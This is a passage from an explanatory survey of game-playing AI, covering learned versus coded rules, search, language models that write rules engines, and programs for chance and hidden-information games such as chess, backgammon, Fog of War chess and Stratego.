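Such errors should be rare in ordinary positions. The share of boards MAV gets right on puzzles rounds to 100.0%, so a search with 2,000 simulations would produce at most about one wrong board. At the 99.6% rate for random boards, it would produce about eight.

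MAV receives only the previous position and a move, so its input doesn't include whether a position has occurred before. Inside the tree, the search can't recognise a draw by repetition unless some code records the earlier positions in the line, and the error rates don't measure this problem.

### Ratings and thinking time

The team ran a tournament of 14,689 chess games between the network of Ruoss and colleagues, versions of MAV, and Stockfish at different skill levels. Stockfish had two seconds per move.

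| Player | Estimated Elo | Time per move |
|---|---|---|
| MAV without search | 2923 | one model call |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 s |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 3131 | 187 s |
| MAV, 1,000 simulations | 3157 | 378 s |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 729 s |
| Stockfish 16, level 19 | 3191 | 2 s |
| Stockfish 16, full strength | 3474 | 2 s |

Search clearly helps MAV, which rates 286 points higher with 2,000 simulations than without search, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of 84%. The search also examines very few positions, whereas Stockfish examined very roughly a million in two seconds. The abstract's comparison of MAV's search budget with a human grandmaster's is generous, because each call to MAV also scores every legal move. With about 30 moves in a typical position, 2,000 simulations produce some 60,000 move values.

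Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings of the searching versions are "not accurate". They anchored the scale to Stockfish's ratings in blitz, where a player has a few seconds for each move, but MAV with 2,000 simulations took about twelve minutes. Stockfish would also be stronger with twelve minutes, so the 265-point gap between the two programs would almost certainly be wider at equal time. Equal time is hard to define, however, because they run on such different hardware.

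The rating scale also differs greatly from those in other papers. The searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues rates 2926 here, level with MAV, but it rated 2299 in their own 2024 tournament. The claim of grandmaster strength is based on games against engines. The only human opponent in the published games had an official rating of 1990, well below master level.

A small search can win inefficiently. In one published game, the program ran 500 simulations a move and queened a pawn against a bare king, but then took 25 more moves to give checkmate. With best play, a king and queen need at most ten. An endgame tablebase would have supplied the shortest mate immediately.

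### How much did the learned rules cost?

The chess tournament didn't include a player that ran the same search with the same MAV values on an ordinary rules engine, so the loss in strength from replacing the engine is unknown. The low error rates suggest that it is small. MuZero's results also suggest a small loss, and they come from a direct comparison with a player that used the exact rules.

Checking the boards with a rules engine would also add little time, because the search has to call a large network for the values anyway. Each simulation took almost 0.4 seconds on average, even though the program ran them in batches of 16. A rules engine can make millions of moves per second, so it could check every board that MAV writes without noticeable delay, and there is no practical reason to leave it out in chess.

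Schultz and colleagues left out the rules engine because many real problems have no exact simulator and because they wanted to move towards a model that searches entirely by itself. The training data poses a difficulty for the first reason. Stockfish scored the chess positions, an exact solver scored the Connect Four positions, and a Hex engine scored the Hex positions. MAV also learned from boards and lists of legal moves that someone first had to get right. Someone working on a problem without a simulator would have no such source of correct answers, and the paper lists this dependence among its limitations.

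MAV didn't replace the rules engine in every board game. The final model wasn't trained well enough to keep track of the Hex board, so a rules engine supplied the legal moves and next positions and determined when the game ended, while MAV supplied only the values. Search with 100 simulations added 171 Elo in Hex and 244 in Connect Four, where MAV also did the rules engine's work. Because the games differ, comparing these gains doesn't isolate the effect of the rules engine.

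### Writing the search out as text

In the search described so far, code decides which position MAV looks at next. The team also trained a version that does the whole search in a single model call, a method they call internal search. The prompt gives a position, the depth of the search tree, and its breadth, which is the number of moves to consider in each position. The model writes MAV's usual list of moves and values, picks the most promising moves, and writes and evaluates the board after each. For deeper trees, it repeats these steps from the new positions. It then carries the values back up the tree by minimax and writes its final choice.

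The model learned this by imitating search trees that the researchers built with Stockfish's evaluations, keeping the five best moves in each position, to a depth of up to three. They wrote the trees out as text and continued MAV's training on a mixture of 40% search trees and 60% ordinary MAV examples. In a published example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After looking one step further along three lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

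Playing strength rose steadily with the length of the written search. The largest search used in the matches had a breadth of four and a depth of two, or at most 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. This figure measures how often the model follows the procedure, not whether the boards in the tree are correct. Nothing outside the model checks the boards, and no parser runs between steps.

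The training trees also didn't teach the quickest way to win, so the model sometimes moved its pieces back and forth in won positions. The researchers therefore stopped these games as soon as one side was 12 pawns ahead. As a result, the ratings for internal search don't measure the ability to finish a won game.

### Queen: a language model with a chess network inside

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a network that already plays chess very well, instead of teaching the language model chess through text. Their model, Queen, which came out of Princeton University in October 2026, joins SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, to a 240-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network processes the current position once, without searching. Connecting layers let the language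 model use Leela's internal numbers for the position at every word it writes. Queen outputs a move, the predicted continuation, and an explanation in prose.

The first stage trained the connecting layers to interpret Leela's numbers. The team wrote programs that generated questions about chess positions and computed the exact answers. The questions covered piece locations, legal moves, captures and checks. Half of the question types were about the current board, and half were about the board after a given sequence of one to eight moves.

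| Question | Present board | After one to eight moves |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces stand | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Legal moves, captures, checks and attacks | 98.97% | 96.07% |

The model hardly ever lost track of a piece, but it was wrong about what the pieces could do on later boards almost 4% of the time. It had to answer directly, whereas MAV writes out the new board before listing the moves. That may explain part of the difference between their error rates, although the tests differ too much to be sure.

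The team then trained Queen on 8,602 explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, screened for illegal and bad moves, and ran seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, Queen explained the position after each of three candidate moves. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish filtered the data throughout. The method resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the search results are prose.

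Bhaskar and colleagues estimated each player's rating from 32 games, four against each of eight engine opponents, on a scale tied to Lichess. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports the paper's rating for the Leela network on its own.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
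| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1782 |
| The same early version without Leela | 514 (lost every game) |

The 514 in the news headline belongs to an early version, so the fair comparison is with 1782, not the finished Queen's 2697. It is also not a definite rating, because a player that loses every game has no definite Elo. Another model that lost all 32 games also got 514, as did an early version that kept Leela but skipped the questions about positions. The test does show that the language model needed both Leela and the questions. Without Leela, it lost every game, even though it received the same position as a written list of pieces and went through the same questions.

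The other ratings are also rough. With 32 games, the margin of error is probably at least 100 points either way, which could explain why Queen's rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in one round before rising again. But a lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is too large to be chance. The leading system, unlike the chatbots it is compared with, contains a specialised chess network.

Queen is 290 points weaker than the Leela network inside it and would score about 16% against that network. The researchers call this loss "verbalization debt", meaning the playing strength lost by putting an expert's judgement into words. To check whether Queen simply copies Leela's move and invents reasons for it, they collected 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them. This is fairly weak evidence of independence, because choosing a different move in such positions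 barely weakens Queen's play.

Queen's written lines are less reliable than its moves. On 1,000 positions from human games, 97.1% of its first moves avoided a mistake, which the team defined as a drop of at least 10 percentage points in expected score, but only 66.6% of its complete lines did. Gemini's lines were slightly worse, at 63.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose from 1 to 5 for its use of chess ideas, giving Queen 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. Sol was judging its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board, and suggest that retraining Queen on its own explanations may spread these errors.

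Queen depends on exact rules at every stage. It receives the correct position for each move, and programs with exact rules generated its early questions and screened its later training data. The chatbot's explanations could be replaced with ones that code assembled from searches and Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. A variant that started training on these was ahead of the original at each of the first four stages, with a rating of 2497 against 2346 at the fourth.

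## Rules written as code by a language model

MAV imitates a rules engine, but a language model can also write one. To build a code world model, a language model reads a game's rules once and writes the engine as an ordinary program. A standard search then calls that program without using the language model again. The rules are explicit code, as in Stockfish.

### General game playing

A general game player must play any game from its rules alone, without preparation for that game. Researchers have held competitions for such programs since 2005. Classically, people describe each game in a formal language, and one search program reads the description and plays. Ludii is a modern language of this kind, with ready-made commands for boards, pieces and moves. Games can also be described in a logic programming language such as Prolog, which Gruteser and colleagues used for their version of chess.

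Writing such descriptions takes practice. *Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira et al., 2025) points out that the Ludii description of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, played on a tic-tac-toe board made of smaller ones, needs nine levels of nested tests to check one move. Language models also struggle with these languages. In a 2024 attempt to have a model write Ludii descriptions, only 72% compiled. Later projects mostly ask for Python or C++, which are far more common in models' training data.

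Becker and colleagues had three models write 12 board games in Python. They renamed the games and pieces so that the models could not recall existing code. Each model wrote each game three times under different instructions, and the researchers checked all 108 programs by playing them. Only 38.9% had no errors, and 24.1% were unplayable. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 55.6% of its programs right. Most of the checkers programs did not enforce the rule that a player must capture when possible. In games that begin with a phase of placing pieces, some programs declared a winner after the first move because the opponent had no pieces yet. These models are now old, and they had one attempt at each program with no feedback.

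### Code World Models for General Game Playing

Feedback from tests makes a large difference. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that first records five games of random moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes Python code for the game from these recordings and the rules in English. Each recorded move becomes a test in which the code must reproduce the next position, the legal moves and any rewards without crashing. If a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and revises the code, with a limit of 500 calls. The system keeps all the versions in a tree, so a bad revision doesn't replace a good version. It chooses which version to revise next, favouring those that pass many tests or have had few revisions.

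The team tried ten games, including four they had invented so that no code for them existed online. They checked the programs on 10,000 moves from 100 new games, in which each side played either at random or with a search. To choose moves, a Monte Carlo tree search used the code to run 1,000 simulations a move. Its opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly without a list of legal moves, and the same kind of search using the game's true rules. The table covers the five games of perfect information, with 200 games against each opponent.

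| Game | Correct on new games | Wins, losses and draws against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Score against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5, 0, 195 | 0 | 50% |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200, 0, 0 | 3 | 48.5% |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 100% | 182, 17, 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Generalised chess | 100% | 200, 0, 0 | 189 | 52% |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200, 0, 0 | 200 | 7.5% |

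The code was very accurate, and Gemini needed only 2 to 17 calls per game on average. Nearly all the wins against Gemini in generalised chess, and every win against it in backgammon, came from Gemini failing to supply a legal move, so they are weak evidence about the quality of play.

The comparison with the true rules is more informative. In four games the generated code did as well or better. Its 62.5% in generalised tic-tac-toe probably reflects an evaluation function that Gemini wrote and the opponent lacked. In backgammon the generated code lost more than nine games in ten, although the paper's text says that neither side clearly won in any of the games. The paper doesn't explain the losses. At an error rate of 0.07%, only about 7% of 100-move sequences would contain a mistake, so either the errors affect something decisive or the cause is something the accuracy measurement didn't cover.

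Generalised chess is also much simpler than chess. Its board has 25 squares, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general, so the code needs no rules for check or pins.

In 2026, Li and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, testing their evolved search program on 360 games that a model had translated from English rules into C++. The program ranked above standard PUCT in 70.4% of the games. This is general game playing in its original form, except that a model writes the game descriptions. For an invented game, however, the code effectively defines the rules, so a bug just produces a slightly different game. The result is therefore strong evidence about the search but weak evidence about how faithfully models translate rules.

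### AutoHarness

Writing only the legality check is a smaller job than writing all the rules. In a chess competition on Kaggle's Game Arena, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were due to illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had that model write code to catch its own illegal moves. During play, the model proposes a move, and if the code rejects it, the model gets a warning and tries again.

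The model learned to write this code by trial and error on 145 text-based games, including chess, checkers and sudoku. The researchers removed lists of available moves from the games' messages. Each version of the code played up to 1,000 steps in ten parallel copies of the game, stopping at the first illegal move. The model then received up to five failures and rewrote the code. Learning took an average of 14.5 rounds on a sample of 32 games. Standard chess took 64 rounds, but two chess variants took 16 and 19, so luck plays a part.

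The finished code let through no illegal moves in 10,000 test steps for each game. This is strong evidence but not proof, since code that lets through an illegal move on 3 steps in 10,000 on average would still pass such a test about 5% of the time. The test also counts only illegal moves that get through, so a chess checker that wrongly rejected every en passant capture would still score 100%.

In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of matches against Flash without the checker. Some of the improvement from the checker comes from avoiding forfeits.

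For 16 single-player games, the team also had the model write code that chooses the moves. This code earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its high reasoning setting, and it needs no language model during play. The difference is small, and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times.

A legality checker can't support a search, because it doesn't compute the position after a move. Lou and colleagues argue that writing the full rules is unnecessary when a simple strategy is enough, but say that two-player games often need search, which would require a code world model. The method also depends on a working copy of the game to report which moves were illegal, so somebody must already have written the rules correctly.

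### How wrong code passes every test

A language model writing a chess program might handle en passant incorrectly in one of two ways. The code could omit en passant captures from the list of legal moves. Or it could list them correctly but treat them as ordinary captures, so it looks for a captured piece on the landing square, finds none and leaves the enemy pawn on the board.

The developers test the program against recorded games of random moves. If a bug shows up in a share r of such games, N independent games will all miss it with probability

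(1 − r)^N

Suppose an en passant capture is possible at some point in 10% of random games. The missing-move bug then causes a test failure in those games, because the tests compare the lists of legal moves. The leftover-pawn bug shows up only if the random player makes the capture. With about 30 legal moves to choose from, that happens in about one game in 300.

| Recorded games | Chance of missing the missing-move bug | Chance of missing the leftover-pawn bug |
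|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 87% |
| 900 | almost 0% | 5% |

A program with the leftover-pawn bug would very likely pass all the tests from five games, the number that Lehrach and colleagues used. Its search would undervalue every en passant capture by about a pawn. The missing-move bug can be worse, because if en passant is the only legal answer to a check, the search wrongly treats the position as checkmate, as Colossus did.

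Published move counts would quickly expose both bugs in chess, but a new game has no published counts. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured the harm from a missing rule in such a game. The game was the generalised chess of Lehrach and colleagues, with an added rule that the player with more material wins if the game reaches 100 half-moves. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between players that search. Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the text given to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and tested each of the 20 programs it wrote on 40 random games. Nine programs passed every test but scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, where equal players would score about 50%. When the text included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

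Random games are a poor test of model-written rules because strong players and look-ahead search reach different positions, in long, careful games that random play rarely produces. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a project in which models write simulators for Atari games, therefore measures separately whether the simulator predicts the next state correctly and whether its predictions help a planner make progress.

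### Finding and fixing the errors

Once somebody finds the leftover-pawn bug, a programmer can fix it for every position by changing a line or two of code, then rerun the tests. A neural network's occasional illegal moves depend on the particular position and can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. The tests with an adversary showed that more training data reduces these moves but doesn't eliminate them.

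Averaging in a search can partly cancel a network's value errors, as it did in Go, but it can't cancel a bug in the rules code. The bug gives the same wrong answer every time, so the search will favor any line of play that the bug makes look good.

Language models can also fail to add a missing rule when shown examples of its effect. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and its smaller version positions where the extra rule had decided the game. The models didn't add the rule in any of 12 runs, even though the error messages showed the correct result beside the wrong one. Nine of the 12 programs were correct on nearly everything else. Newer models may do better, but stating the rule in the text reliably fixed the problem, and the model then coded it at the first attempt. A complete set of rules is therefore more useful than extra recorded games.

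Some checks need no recordings. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) test whether the code runs, then play 100 random games to check general properties. For example, an unfinished game must offer a legal move, and the same move from the same position must always give the same result. They also have a stronger language model write roughly five short scenarios for each game from its rules, such as a winning position or an illegal move that the code should reject.

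On seven games, code written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, passed 98.4% of the basic checks and 84.6% of the general ones, but only 33.8% of the scenarios. So a program can run smoothly and behave consistently but still get the game's rules wrong. The scenarios may themselves contain mistakes, and Serapio and colleagues warn that code that passes every test could still have bugs that weaken a search.

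Code for a very small game can be checked in every reachable position. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with a correct one in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a search. For larger games, a model checker such as the one used by Gruteser and colleagues can look for deadlocks, positions where no move is possible. A deadlock that the code does not score as the end of the game is a bug. Developers can also have two models write the rules separately and compare their move counts, as chess programmers do with perft. A difference in the counts helps developers find the faulty position, but the comparison can miss an error if both models misread the same sentence of the rules.

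### Evaluation and hidden information

Correct rules do not include an evaluation function. In most of their games, Lehrach and colleagues scored a new position by averaging the results of ten random playouts from it. They also had Gemini write evaluation functions and chose the best by tournament, since there were no correct values to test them against. These functions helped in only two of the ten games. The heuristics of Li and colleagues were more elaborate but still rarely won points against specialised engines.

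A developer could instead train a network by self-play on the generated code, as AlphaZero was trained on hand-written rules. Lehrach and colleagues trained small networks on their code for 10 million moves against an opponent that moved at random. In the games of perfect information, the search beat these networks in nearly every pairing that wasn't drawn. A network trained on generated code would also learn any mistakes in that code.

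In games with hidden cards, the program also needs code that generates complete deals consistent with what the player has seen, because a search can't start from a position that is partly hidden. In gin rummy, Gemini used all 500 calls without producing correct code. Its code handled about 75% of new moves correctly (the paper's text gives 79%), and its deal-generating function passed 54% of its tests. The program forfeited 94% of its games against a search with the true rules, but it beat Gemini playing directly, because Gemini forfeited almost every game.

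Those results came from recorded games that showed all the cards. When the recordings showed only what one player could see, the card-guessing function passed 10% of its tests in gin rummy. Checking moves can't reveal this kind of error. In one of Aguilar Martín's tests, generated code for tic-tac-toe with hidden information handled every tested move correctly but showed the players the right information only 2% of the time.

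## Unknown rules, chance and hidden information

A rules engine is most useful in a game like chess, where the rules are public, each move leads to exactly one position and both players see the whole board. Many games lack at least one of these features. A program may have no rules engine to search with, dice may decide what happens after a move, or the opponent may be able to hide pieces.

### Atari games: searching without a simulator

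The standard test of learning without rules is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. MuZero chose among at most 18 actions, using the last 32 screens and 32 joystick actions as input. Its model mainly predicted how an action would affect the score.

Strictly speaking, these games have exact rules, because each is a program that researchers run on an emulator. By convention, the agent may play on the emulator but not search with it.

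Researchers report Atari scores on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. In 2019 Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with agents that neither learned a model nor used search.

| Agent | Learned model and search | Median score | Mean score | Screens of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| R2D2 | No | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
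| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |
| LASER | No | 431% | not given | 200 million |
| Rainbow | No | 231% | not given | 200 million |

MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of the 57 Atari games. Its lead was proportionally larger when experience was limited. The Reanalyze version reran its search on old games with the latest network, which gave it better training targets without new play. The limited setting still used 200 million screens, about 39 days of continuous play, and the full setting used 20 billion, more than ten years of play.

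Search at play time contributed little to this. MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision, and in the 2019 tests the gains levelled off at around 100. It still did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy network's choice. Errors in the learned model may be part of the reason, but a perfect simulator barely raised MuZero's typical score in the 2020 tests, so looking further ahead may help less in most of these games.

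Search mattered much more in training. In Ms. Pacman, the team replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without any search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version matched R2D2's score but finished far below MuZero. In another test, MuZero learned to play well with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the eight actions available, and it improved faster with more simulations.

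Later work has mostly reduced the amount of search and play needed. Danihelka et al. (2022) introduced the Gumbel versions of the algorithm in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, which matched the best Atari results and did much better than earlier versions when simulations were few. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* reviewed MuZero's successors in 2023. One of them, EfficientZero, scored above the human average on Atari after only two hours of play. Among other changes, it added a term to MuZero's loss that pushes each predicted hidden state towards the one the network computes from the real next screen. The review also mentions that MuZero has been used commercially to compress video.

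A learned model makes the most sense when nobody can supply the rules as code. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants an AI opponent for a commercial video game but has no access to its source code. Another example is a game still in design, where a programmer would have to update the rules engine after every change.

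### Chance: splitting a move in two

MuZero's dynamics function returns one next state for each move, so it can't represent a dice roll. Suppose a coin toss follows White's move, and White sees the result before choosing between moves x and y. After heads, x wins and y loses, and after tails the reverse is true. White can always win, so the position is worth +1. A model with a single next state has to merge heads and tails. In the merged state, x and y each win half the time, so the model values the position at 0.

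*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which handles chance by splitting each transition into two steps. The program first predicts the afterstate, the position after the move but before the chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls. From the afterstate, the network predicts a value and the probability of each chance outcome. The dynamics function then takes the afterstate and one outcome and returns the next hidden state.

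The search tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. At a decision node, the program picks a move with the PUCT formula, as MuZero does. At a chance node, it samples an outcome from the predicted probabilities. In the coin example, about half the simulations go through heads and half through tails. The search learns to play x in one branch and y in the other, and the average value approaches +1.

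The model also has to learn what the possible outcomes are. During training, an extra network assigns what happened next in the real game to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is. Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post with the paper's title, reports that in Go the model gave all the probability to one code, which is correct because Go has no dice. In backgammon it used 21 codes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

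The team's 2022 tests included 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles on a 4×4 grid and merges equal ones. After each slide, a new tile appears on a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. HyperAI's summary of the paper gives rounded average scores of 500,000 points for both Stochastic MuZero and AlphaZero searching with the exact simulator, and 300,000 for MuZero. The learned model again matched search with the exact simulator, but only once it could represent chance.

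Programs that use coded rules have done better in 2048. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, Guei's January 2023 dissertation, reports an average of 625,377 points for a program that looks up tile patterns in large tables of learned weights and searches with the exact rules, averaging over the random tiles. It puts Stochastic MuZero at about 510,000. The two programs differ in evaluation, search and training, so the gap doesn't measure the value of exact rules. It does show that a program can match AlphaZero in a game without matching the best program.

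An independent test in 2023 was less favourable to Stochastic MuZero. Niu and colleagues found it only slightly ahead of MuZero in ordinary 2048, and it began to perform poorly when they increased the number of possible new tiles from two to five.

In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero equalled an AlphaZero that searched with the true simulator, according to *PureTD* (2026), a paper on a backgammon program that plays without search. Stochastic MuZero also beat the strong free program GNUbg on its Grandmaster setting while examining far fewer positions. That setting looks three moves ahead, with about 20 legal moves at each turn and 21 rolls between turns, so it examines

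20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20 ≈ 3.5 million

positions. The *PureTD* paper adds that the 2022 comparison with GNUbg did not fully account for running time, and running a large network costs much more than evaluating a position in GNUbg. The multiplication also suggests why a learned model holds up well here. Each extra turn multiplies the number of positions by about 420, so searches in backgammon stay shallow and the model's errors have few steps in which to grow.

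### Hidden information: why the rules are not enough

Once dice are rolled, every player can see the result. In poker, some cards stay hidden, so a player can know every rule and every probability and still not know what a move is worth.

In a tiny poker game, two players each put one chip in the pot. The bettor receives a king or a jack with equal probability and keeps it secret. The caller always holds a queen, and both players know it. The bettor can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, and then the higher card wins.

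The bettor should always bet with the king. Checking with the jack always loses one chip. Betting with the jack is a bluff, which wins one chip if the caller folds and loses two if the caller calls. The value of the bluff therefore depends on what the caller believes a bet means, even when the cards, the rules and the move are the same.

| How often the bettor bluffs with a jack | Caller's best reply to a bet | Bettor's average result |
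|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 0 |
| One time in three | Folding and calling do equally well | +⅓ chip |
| Always | Call | 0 |

An ordinary look-ahead search gets this game wrong. It would treat both cards as visible, conclude that a caller with the queen will call a bet from the jack, and never bluff. The caller could then fold to every bet, and the bettor's average winnings would drop from a third of a chip to nothing. The bettor should instead bluff with the jack at random, one time in three. If the caller calls two bets in three, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

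The bettor who holds a jack must also consider how they would play a king, because the caller's reply depends on how often a bet comes from a king. A search must therefore include positions that the program can rule out from its own cards. Kubíček and Lisý give the example of a player who holds two kings. A search that covers only the hands consistent with those kings implicitly assumes that the opponent can see them.

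### Solving many positions together

Programs for these games usually start from all the positions that fit the public information, such as the bets in poker. They build one game tree from these positions and require each player to choose the same way in positions they can't tell apart. They then look for an equilibrium, often with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which plays through the tree repeatedly. After each pass, both players shift probability towards moves that would have done better so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of their strategies approaches an equilibrium. The program then draws its move at random from the resulting probabilities.

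*Student of Games* (2021), a project involving Google DeepMind, combined learning from self-play with a search that expands the game tree while counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) solves it. The same algorithm played chess and Go strongly, beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, and beat the best earlier program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive they can rarely see. The team also proved that the algorithm approaches perfect play as computation and network capacity increase. One method can cover games with and without hidden information because in a game like chess, where nothing is hidden, the set of possible positions has only one member.

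The method needs exact rules to build its tree, and it must also track every possible position. Two-player Texas hold'em has at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards. Other games have far more, and researchers have handled them in different ways.

| System | Game | Use of coded rules | Learned parts | Search at play time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of Games (2021) | Chess, Go, poker, Scotland Yard | Training and search | Guidance and evaluation | Yes, in all four games |
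| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | Training | Policy | None |
| Obscuro (2025) | Fog of War chess | Search | Evaluation, taken from Stockfish 14 | Yes; each doubling of time gained 16–47 Elo |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | Training and search | Policy, evaluation and guesses at hidden pieces | Yes; gained about 123 Elo |
| LAMIR (2025) | Goofspiel, a bidding game | Training | Game model, policy and evaluation | Yes; won 54–80% against a player without search |

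### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the king. Players always know their own legal moves, so the rules engine can still list them, but it can't determine where the opponent's queen is. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe Obscuro, a program that plays the game, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

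The set that poker programs search would be hopelessly large here. It has to include every position that the opponent might consider possible, every position that the opponent might think the program considers possible, and so on. It can reach 10^18 positions. Obscuro avoids listing them:

1. The program keeps a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and picks at most a few hundred at random.
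2. It combines these with the tree left over from its previous move. It drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is not the real one.
3. A version of CFR computes approximate equilibrium strategies for this tree.
4. The program adds new positions to the tree. One player follows the current strategy, while the other also tries moves it hasn't explored much, in the manner of PUCT. Stockfish 14 scores the new positions as if both players could see everything.
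5. Steps 3 and 4 run in parallel until time runs out, and the program then chooses among at most three moves.

Step 2 can remove positions that matter, so the method has no general guarantee, but it works well in practice. In August 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4 at three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. It also scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program. It ran on consumer hardware and used nothing trained specifically for this game.

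More thinking time improved play at every step the researchers tested. Doubling it from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second per move gave a score of 56.4% against the version with less time, or about 45 Elo, and doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds gave 52.3%, or about 16 Elo. The full program scored 81.9% against a version whose evaluation counted only material and visible squares. That simpler version still scored 55% against the previous best program, so the improved search helped even without Stockfish.

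Obscuro played better when its randomness was limited. The normal version scored 70.2% against one that could choose among all the moves in its computed strategy. An approximate equilibrium presumably leaves some probability on bad moves, and a program that occasionally plays them will lose games for no benefit.

### Stratego without search and with it

In Stratego, a program cannot list positions as Obscuro does, because there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type becomes known only in battle.

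DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), played Stratego without search. Its network learned through self-play, using a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, and chose moves directly. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and described this as human expert level.

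In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) dispute how much DeepNash's ranking on Gravon means. By 2022, most strong players had left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The researchers built a rival program, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the 2023 results support their argument.

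Their own program, Ataraxos, first appeared in November 2025 in a paper originally titled *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3–4.5 million for DeepNash. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer works.

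Ataraxos chooses each move by search, without solving for an equilibrium. A belief network, trained on self-play games in which the true pieces are recorded, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, the program plays out continuations from many such predictions, using its policy network for both sides, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. It then shifts the policy network's probabilities towards the better moves for this one decision, much as a training step would, and samples its move from the adjusted probabilities.

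| Version | Elo | Computing time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 2095 | 0.004 s |
| Search with the belief network | 2218 | 1.26 s |
| Search with untrained guesses about the pieces | 2148 | 1.07 s |
| Search free to depart from the policy network | 1733 | 1.26 s |

The 123 Elo gained from search corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the same network without search. In the last row, where nothing holds the program close to its policy network, the search finds moves that beat only its own way of playing, and the program becomes 362 points weaker than with no search. The benefit of the belief network is less certain, because the margins of error for the second and third rows overlap slightly. Sokota and colleagues also caution that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly.

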